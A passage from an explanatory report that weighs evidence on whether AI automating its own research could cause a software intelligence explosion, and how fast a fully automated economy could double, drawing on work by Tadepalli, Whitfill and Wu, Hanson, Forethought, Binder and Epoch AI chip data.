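| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |
| Four measures pooled by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | not within 12 orders of magnitude |
| Computer vision, Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 110 weeks |
| Computer vision, Epoch AI | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 90 weeks |
| Language models, Epoch AI | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 43 weeks |

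Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so it is unclear from history whether software progress would accelerate on fixed chips. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.07, it would accelerate so slowly that the doubling time would still be about two weeks when the trillionfold improvement was used up, nearly five years later.

The widest disagreement is over how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a finished system. With research input tripling annually, those rates imply values of r from 0.4 to 2.1. Tadepalli varies all the inputs of his model at random and finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

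Past efficiency gains also may not carry over to a laboratory whose chips are fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The other changes gave a gain of only about 2.6-fold over the eleven years. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, better ones will achieve little without more chips to train on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that laboratories looked for methods suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. AI researchers on fixed chips would have reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows how much they would find.

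### Whether research needs more chips as well as more minds

Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which require chips. A million digital researchers sharing the chips that once served a thousand might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. In the simple model, which leaves out this limit, research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quantifies this objection with the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing in research. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance if researchers choose experiments more carefully or run them at a smaller scale. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort no matter how many researchers there are.

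The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. If computing and thinking start out equal and carry equal weight in the formula Whitfill and Wu use, unlimited thinking multiplies research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That limit is twofold if σ is 0.5, tenfold if σ is about 0.77 and 512-fold if σ is 0.9. A value below 1 therefore allows a large burst but rules out endless acceleration, unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

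To estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 firm-years. Computing became far cheaper over that time while wages did not. If laboratories responded by shifting heavily towards computing, the two inputs are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu compared research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices, and found σ = 2.58. By that estimate, a limited supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

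A second estimate counts only near-frontier experiments, since realistic experiments grow with the best models and the number a laboratory can run may be what matters. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments. Better software wouldn't help either, because it increases the effective computing power available for experiments and for the final model by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same.

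Neither estimate is solid. The first rests on better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second assumes that every firm's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year, a ratio Whitfill and Wu took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests almost the reverse for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the second estimate if it was the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

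Cunningham's later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories randomly give some teams extra people and others extra chips, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### Whether the slowest step sets the pace

The chip shortage is an example of the LessWrong commenter's argument about the slowest step. The commenter calculated that the two million leading AI chips due to ship in 2024 could do the work of about 46,500 people. A company that bought 15% of them and used half for research would gain about 3,500 digital researchers, too few for an explosion. But that count assumes a fixed level of software efficiency. After ten doublings of efficiency, the same chips would run 3.6 million digital researchers.

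Tadepalli offers a way to check Kokotajlo's guess that research could still go more than ten times faster overall. He observes that quantity can't always replace quality. He suggests that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So he separates efficiency, the output AI gets from each unit of computing on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

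If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and has unlimited computing power for them, human researchers can move to the tasks that remain. Their number then limits total research to

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people could do alone. Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another. At σ = 0 the expression is Amdahl's law, and a tenfold gain requires AI to do 90% of the tasks. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, AI would need to do only 60%. If progress keeps pace with research, the more than thirtyfold speed-up needed for weekly doubling means automating 97% of the tasks in the first case and about 74% in the second.

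Kokotajlo's tenfold speedup is therefore possible well before full automation if research tasks can partly substitute for one another. But Tadepalli took his value of 0.61 from a general model of AI automation, not from observing laboratories, and the range he considers acceptable starts at zero. His model also omits the chips that experiments need, the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

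The share α can also rise, and Tadepalli estimates how fast from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. He estimates that each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research that only people could do before. He concludes that an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, since neither can replace the other. If capability lags, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if efficiency lags, a fixed number of digital researchers must cover more and more tasks.

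At Tadepalli's central estimate, capability passes the test comfortably, scoring 3.45 against a threshold of 1, while efficiency barely passes at 1.07. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws.

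The high capability score may be an overestimate, because it assumes that only length separates the research tasks AI can do from those it can't. A short task may still demand judgment that AI lacks. The model also underrates AI that could choose research directions better than any person. It would count such AI as only somewhat more efficient, though some forecasters expect that skill to drive an intelligence explosion.

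The commenter also said that judging the results is a slow step that more chips wouldn't fix. Once a system gets top marks on every human-written test, the tests no longer show which changes are improvements. AI could write harder tests, but people might not be able to tell whether these measured anything useful. Ord similarly worries that because much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, it may stall where no such check exists.

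Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that process needs, the total falls by only half. Some components are also already close to their limits. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might accelerate first in easily checked work such as mathematics and programming, though a discovery there could carry over to broader work.

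### What the measurements show so far

One way to test whether the feedback is strong enough is to measure how much more research gets done when models improve. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining the results of many tests. In Epoch's data, models trained with twice the computing power score about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

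If r is 1, progress sustains itself only when a doubling of software at least doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling requires each point to add about 15% to research effort. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not established that AI helped engineers, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, staff surveyed for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview said they were about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises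 research effort by about half. To reach the threshold, it would have to double research effort, which corresponds to a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger. They believe the fourfold figure is too high because it is the staff's own impression and covers only part of the work of research. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain would amount to only 4% per point.

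Still, the threshold is as uncertain as r. If algorithms have really been improving tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and each point has to add only 7%, which is less than the 9% estimate. But research input may now be growing much faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The available data are poor, and although they best support the conclusion that the threshold lies ahead, other defensible inputs would reverse it.

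Cunningham and colleagues' result is also compatible with Tadepalli's, because they ask whether AI contributes enough to research now, while Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run as AI takes over a growing share of the work. The feedback could be too weak today and become strong enough later.

Another widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli cites, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Progress sped up, but laboratories were also training on far more chips. Tadepalli adopts an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth. At the faster rate, software alone would have doubled the horizon about every 285 days.

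A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours, and METR says it can't measure horizons beyond that. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. The horizon could therefore lengthen rapidly while research stayed slow and no intelligence explosion occurred.

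Companies' internal figures are more relevant but harder to interpret. Anthropic has reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but a laboratory can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In company tests, models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

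Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would help settle how much AI is speeding up its own development. Almost no public data exist on the cost of running AI researchers. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings.

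Ord shows that no measurement over a finite period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has reached. But the estimated chance of an explosion should rise with evidence that each improvement is making the next one come faster, or that laboratories are completing the feedback loop in less time. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report how long the loop takes.

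### How long a takeoff might last

Forecasts of how long a takeoff in AI ability would last depend on where the forecaster starts counting. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, counts from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the group estimates this would take a year and a half if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Gan treats the figure as a judgment rather than a measurement.

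In the model that Gan builds around this estimate, better AI makes research ten times as fast by the end of the period as at the beginning, which matches Kokotajlo's threshold for an intelligence explosion. Computing power also doubles every six months, so the laboratory finishes with eight times as much as it started with. If quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research, as in one of Gan's examples, the same takeoff would last about 32 months with no new chips, instead of 18. Added chips therefore account for a good part of the speed in this scenario, and the 18-month forecast does not show how fast software could improve research by itself.

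80,000 Hours describes a fast scenario and a slow one, and a year and a half falls between the two. The simple model can produce either scenario, depending on r.

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated don't show whether progress would then speed up. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. If r is below 1, such an AI could build a successor, and that successor another, with each doubling in efficiency taking longer than the last.

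In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) whether the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Computing power for training has been growing four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so effective compute doubles roughly every three months. At three times that rate, it would double about once a month from new chips and better software combined.

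## Estimates of how fast an automated economy could double

The LessWrong commenter who took foom to mean weekly doubling was thinking of robots and factories, which can't keep doubling without more mines, power plants and machine tools. If machines could build all of these without human labour, physical production might grow faster and faster, in what people call an industrial explosion.

Researchers have estimated how fast an automated economy could double using the history of economic growth, the earnings of factories and robots, government records of what each industry buys, and the limits that physics and biology place on machines that copy themselves. Most estimates that assume today's production methods give a doubling time of about a year. Estimates of weeks either extrapolate from two past jumps in growth or assume technology that nobody has built yet.

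### Past jumps in the growth rate

Although Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's version of foom in 2008, he has published some of the shortest estimates of how fast the world economy could double. His estimates describe an economy in which many firms advance together, and don't require one project to get far ahead of the others.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted growth curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three eras of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, described the data well. In each era, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and it grew about a hundred times as fast as in the era before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new era might begin within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years.

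According to *Phase Shifts*, an online essay about Hanson's argument, output doubled every 225,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. The growth rate jumped 250-fold and then 60-fold. In a 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quotes, he applied the same two factors to the next jump and got a doubling time of between a week and a month.

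That range doesn't follow from the 15 years he gave as the current doubling time. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. The range does follow if the economy first speeds up to doubling about every six years, which *Phase Shifts* reports that Hanson expects by the end of the industrial era. The same jumps lead to much slower growth if they start from the 25-year doubling time that Astral Codex Ten gives for world output.

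| Doubling time before the jump | After a 60-fold jump | After a 250-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 15 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 6 years | 5 weeks | 9 days |

Hanson's own figures have also varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he sent to a mailing list in 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. The 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, opens by saying that he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called this opening a bit too bold, because his last draft had said only that a break just as dramatic might happen.

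The method's main weakness is that it relies on only two past jumps. It also gives no mechanism for a third. The early data are very poor. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built his own statistical model of the period wrote that fancy mathematics might give no more insight than verbal debate. But Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has published the argument that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration. History is a reason not to dismiss weekly doubling outright, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely it is.

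If the next era also multiplied output by a few hundred, with output doubling every week, it would last about two months, since a 300-fold increase takes just over eight doublings.

### What factories and robots earn

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar start from present-day machines and expect AI to direct human workers first. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple the output of firms, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double the workforce. Together these would be a one-time gain of roughly tenfold. For production to keep doubling after that, robots, which factories can make more of, have to replace human workers.

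Their first estimate of how fast robots could then multiply asks how long a factory takes to produce its own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of the factory's capital / value it adds in a year

A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year takes one year to produce its own value, and a factory that adds half as much takes two. The note gives the formula upside down, but this example is correct. For US manufacturing in 2022, the note lists $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. Both figures must be trillions, since all private equipment and business structures in the United States come to about $27 trillion. The ratio is about two years either way.

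Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this to about a year or less. The formula ignores wages, which make up roughly half the cost of producing capital, but robots should cost less than people and can run the factory day and night. AI management might also make the same machines two to four times as productive.

The formula has two other faults, which partly cancel. It leaves out compounding, although machines built in the first month can help build more in the second. If factories reinvest everything continuously, $2.6 trillion of output on $5.4 trillion of capital gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. The formula also leaves out the output needed to replace worn-out machines. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

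The second estimate divides the cost of a humanoid robot by what it could earn in a year. This formula is also inverted in the note. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average person would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought raises the five-month estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, for two reasons. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because owners can spread the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to recover its cost in about one year, so the charge would be ten times as high. Second, a five-month doubling would require people or robots to build factories in weeks, which now takes a year or two. Cheap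 AI labour for engineering and management might then halve the estimate.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second estimate. Their main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

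### What every industry needs from the others

A factory depends on other industries for its steel, electricity and machine tools, and they would all have to double too. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tries to account for all these industries. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, has already automated all labour, and that no other technology improves.

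His data are the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain:

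(I − A)x = gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the goods it uses up, including replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it needs. I is the identity matrix, so the left side is the output that remains after industries take what they use up. The right side is the new capital required for every industry to grow at the rate g. Only one mix of industries allows them all to grow at the same rate with nothing left over, and its g is the fastest sustainable growth rate if people consume nothing.

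That mix is much heavier on industry than today's economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of posts in which Binder explains the calculation, construction rises from under 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from about 1% to 17%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%.

The table gives the doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to the ones above it.

| Costs included | Present working hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
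|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The last row matters more than all the physical costs together. It comes from a standard economic model of how much people would save if investment paid extremely well. Binder suspects that rivalry would raise saving further. If two countries start equal and can both grow at 80% a year, but one reinvests everything and the other half, the first will produce twice as much as the second after two years.

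### Why a six-week robot doesn't mean a six-week economy

Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. It would work all 8,760 hours of the year and replace labour costing $30 an hour, which makes it worth about $263,000 a year. By the same reasoning, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a payback time of about a week for a computer server. (That looks too short. A $425,000 server that does the work of 130 people, each working 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, takes nearly three weeks to pay for itself.)

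Neither figure is the doubling time of an economy. Suppose a workshop has $1 million worth of machines and needs a $30,000 robot to run them. It makes $700,000 worth of new machines and robots a year with the robot and nothing without it. The owner could say that the robot pays for itself in 16 days. But a second workshop, including its robot, costs $1.03 million, so workshops that reinvest everything take about a year to double. If the robot were free, they would double only 11 days sooner.

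Robots pay for themselves quickly at first because labour is scarce. The first ones take jobs where machines, materials and electricity are already available. Once robots are plentiful, an additional one has nothing to operate until someone builds a factory for it to work in.

Binder's figures show the same thing on a larger scale. If labour cost nothing, the doubling time at present working hours would fall only from 15 months to 14. Higher costs matter more. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, but in his own series a tenfold increase in robot prices and computing needs lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25. That is still fast, but the change is substantial.

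### The first doubling

Today's economy would need several years to double, because it produces far too many consumer goods and services and too few machines to grow at the maximum rate. Binder estimates that electricity generation, which is already large and capital-intensive, would double in about four years and again in another two.

A simple model gives a similar answer. Let the old economy stay the same size and put a fraction f of its yearly output into a new, fully automated one, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. The automated economy matches the old one after a time

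T = ln(1 + 1/f) / g

With a 14-month doubling time, g is about 0.59 a year. Total output then doubles after four years if f is 10%, nearly eight years if it is 1%, and almost twelve if it is 0.1%. Cutting the investment a hundredfold only triples the doubling time for total output, because the automated economy soon supplies most of its own investment.

The agreement between Binder's estimate and Forethought's is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were fully independent. Both rely on data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for bringing their first method to their attention. Some categories in the tables are also too broad. Advanced chips are grouped with ordinary ones, for example, so a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips would not show up. But a one-week doubling would be possible with today's methods only if the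 estimates were wrong by a factor of about fifty, and no correction Binder considers is close to that large.

### How construction lags limit growth

The balanced-growth equation assumes that a factory starts working as soon as somebody pays for it. Suppose that all capital takes a time L to come into service. By then the economy will be 2^(L/T) times as large, where T is its doubling time, and it will need that much more new capital. The economy therefore has to set aside enough output for its future size:

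(I − A)x = g × 2^(L/T) × Bx

If the economy makes a single good, this simplifies to

T = T₀ × 2^(L/T)

where T₀ is the doubling time without any lag. T appears on both sides, so the easiest way to solve the equation is by trial. For an economy that would double every year without a lag, a one-year lag gives T = 1.56 years, since 2^(1/1.56) is also 1.56. The wait slows growth by about a third, which is why *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats construction lags as a manageable problem.

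If the economy doubled every week, a one-year lag would make the factor 2^52. Every factory that opened today would have to come from materials and machines set aside a year earlier, when the economy was 4.5 quadrillion times smaller. The next table shows how quickly capital would have to reproduce itself, if it could start work at once, for the economy to double weekly despite the lag.

| Construction lag | Doubling time needed without the lag |
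|---|---|
| none | 1 week |
| 1 week | 3.5 days |
| 4 weeks | 10.5 hours |
| 12 weeks | 2.5 minutes |
| 26 weeks | 9 milliseconds |
| 52 weeks | about a tenth of a nanosecond |

More productive machines can't make up for a long lag before they come into service. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that when the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, the growth rate depends on the productivity of capital only through its logarithm. If machines became a hundred times as productive but still took a year to come into service, the economy would double about every 12 weeks.

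Builders commit materials gradually, so Binder counts the average lag between committing materials and finishing a factory as half the construction period. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which gives an average lag of 12 weeks. In an economy that doubles yearly, that lag raises the effective cost of capital by 17%.

But the halving rule gives far too low a factor when growth is very fast, because the earliest materials become overwhelmingly expensive. In an economy that doubles weekly, the rule gives a factor of 4,096 for such a factory, while averaging the true factor over all 24 weeks of construction gives about a million. An economy could double weekly only if nearly everything it needed, including power plants and chip factories, took at most a few weeks to build and start up.

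### How doubling times might fall to weeks

Part of the reduction in doubling time from a year to a week would require no inventions. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for faster growth using methods that industry has already used. Robots don't need offices or canteens. Cheaper, less durable machines would be better than ones that last 30 years if the economy doubled yearly. Old methods might also come back, because a steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel. Binder combines the best methods from US tables going back to 1947 and gets doubling times of four to eight months. He thinks known methods can't go much faster.

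A commenter on that post calculated that a self-copying machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in five weeks, because most industrial processes speed up as they shrink. The commenter named ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions. The figure is for a workshop, and nobody has shown that a whole supply chain would scale the same way.

Forethought derives faster doubling times from experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry produces more. Across the US economy, cost halves after about three doublings of production. Computer chips need only a fifth of a doubling, and some chemicals need as many as ten. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need between one and five doublings. Each time the cost of making robots halves, so does the time it takes for their number to double.

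Their assumptions lead to weekly doubling, starting from a doubling time of one year and the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers have built so far.

| Doublings of production that halve the cost | Robots when doubling becomes weekly | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 14 billion | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 38 trillion | 7.1 years |

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, so weekly doubling would come before that limit in all three cases. Under their middle assumption, the doubling time would eventually fall to a few hours.

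The weak point is that the calculation starts from humanoid robots. Manufacturers have made so few that the total could grow a billionfold, which leaves room for costs to fall a very long way along the experience curve. Older industries have much less room. The world already uses about 18 terawatts of power, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth is 10,000 terawatts, or about nine more doublings. If halving the cost takes three doublings, the doubling time for power plants would fall from one year to about six weeks before they reached that limit. If it takes five, the doubling time would fall to about three and a half months. Forethought acknowledges that any necessary kind of capital with a less favourable curve could hold everything else back. The calculation also leaves out construction lags, which would have to shrink just as quickly.

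Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to judge how fast an automated economy might eventually double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build anything else. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. These animals are good evidence that physics allows complicated, self-directed machines to copy themselves in days or weeks, but weaker evidence about economies. A rat population can double in six weeks when food is plentiful, but the farms that grow the food don't double with it. If industrial machines doubled weekly, their supply of refined materials and energy would have to double weekly too.

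Nanotechnology is supposed to remove this difference. Forethought imagines tiny machines that multiply like organisms, then switch, either automatically or on instructions from AI, to building progressively larger and more complex machines. Small objects can absorb materials faster relative to their mass and take less time to build. Nobody has yet invented the machines this would require, which would have to assemble a wide range of structures at very small scale, copy themselves from raw materials without human help, and switch reliably from copying to building.

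How long the inventions take depends partly on how much AI can do without laboratories. Davidson and Hadshar say AI might develop nanotechnology before any industrial explosion, but they warn that some technologies may not speed up until the explosion is under way, because the experiments require physical equipment. A superhuman designer can choose better experiments and run fewer of them, but some results still take time to appear. For example, testing whether a new catalyst survives a year of use takes a year, unless researchers rely on a shorter test.

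### Objections about automation, energy and regulation

All these estimates assume that machines can already do the work. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who predict a few extra percentage points of growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder concedes that they may be right about that.

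The economists Jones and Tonetti show why partial automation could have a much smaller effect. In their model, tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving ones hold back total output. They calculate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used improved at the historical rate. Productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have grown 87% less by 2023 than it actually did. Most of the gains came from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving machines at the tasks they already did.

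Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can move to the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still required people, the whole workforce could do those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

Binder's reply is reasonable for the yearly doubling he defends, but it gives little support to weekly doubling. A 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings. With a one-year doubling time, engineers would have more than four years to automate the remaining work, and people would have time to retrain for it. With a one-week doubling time, the labour would run out in a month. Growth on the scale of the experience curves would require even more automation. For robots to multiply 140,000-fold, as they do in the middle case, people could be necessary for no more than one task in 140,000.

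Energy limits growth even if machines do every task. A power plant has to generate as much energy as it took to build before it can add anything to the supply. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this, so an economy running only on them could not double every week, however good its robots were. Binder accepts that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that climate damage limits the burning of coal and gas. He estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

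In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that a fast-growing economy would use cheap, disposable infrastructure, which could shorten the payback time. A solar panel contains a lot of glass and metal because it has to last 25 years. A thin plastic film coated with perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that manufacturers have barely begun to use at scale, might last one year but take far less energy to make. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, such a system could in theory repay the energy used to build it in about ten days.

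The factories and machines that make the film would need energy too. With these included, and allowing for transport between factories, the power supply could double in ten days to a month. That answers the objection that solar energy could never support doubling in weeks. But even this design, which relies on optimistic estimates for technologies that nobody has tested together, would take longer than a week to double. Even with unlimited energy, today's machine tools and steelworks would need months to double.

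Governments might forbid or slow the process, but Binder thinks they couldn't stop it for long, because a state or country that allowed it would become vastly richer and militarily stronger than its neighbours. In an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. He also thinks slow adoption matters little, because a few years of delay are small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

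This argument is that an industrial explosion would eventually happen somewhere, but it doesn't establish how fast it would be. Waiting for permits adds to the construction lag, so a one-year wait lengthens a one-year doubling time to about 1.6 years. In the summary of Binder's interview, the economy doubles roughly every year even under heavy regulation, but his estimate of four to eight months assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory delay entirely. An economy could not double weekly if approving a factory took even a month, unless owners obtained approval long in advance.

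The timing also depends on how many countries refuse to take part. If the whole world put 10% of its output into automated industry, that industry would match the rest of the economy after about four years. If only a few permissive countries took part, and invested 0.1% of world output, it would take almost twelve years. Neighbours would have most of that time to respond if the permissive countries' industry doubled no faster than about once a year.

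## What production records for chips, power and robots show

AI computing capacity already grows faster than the one-year doubling that Binder and Forethought projected for a fully automated economy. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. The factories that make those chips take years to build, and their total capacity has grown far more slowly. Chip designers have made up the difference by improving their chips and by taking production capacity away from other products, but neither method would bring the doubling time close to a week.

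### The supply of AI computing power

Analysts count AI computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. By early 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The total includes chips that companies have received but not yet installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of the underlying estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. If that factor stayed the same over time, the error would not change the doubling time.

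Epoch AI earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months. That estimate covered the total computing power available since 2022, so it included the rush after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. The nine-month figure covers only additions since 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, appear in the sales figures.

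A single product can grow much faster. Broadcom supplies Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of its TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, or in about 13 weeks, though this is one company's shipments in one quarter. The number of chips rose by 65%, to about 800,000, and the rest of the gain came from a shift to more powerful chips.

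Better chips probably account for about half of the industry's growth too. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If that rate has held since 2024, the number of chips sold has grown only 1.56-fold a year, doubling every 19 months.

Peak speed may also understate the improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, the capacity to run agents doubled about every five and a half months.

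### Chip factories and their suppliers

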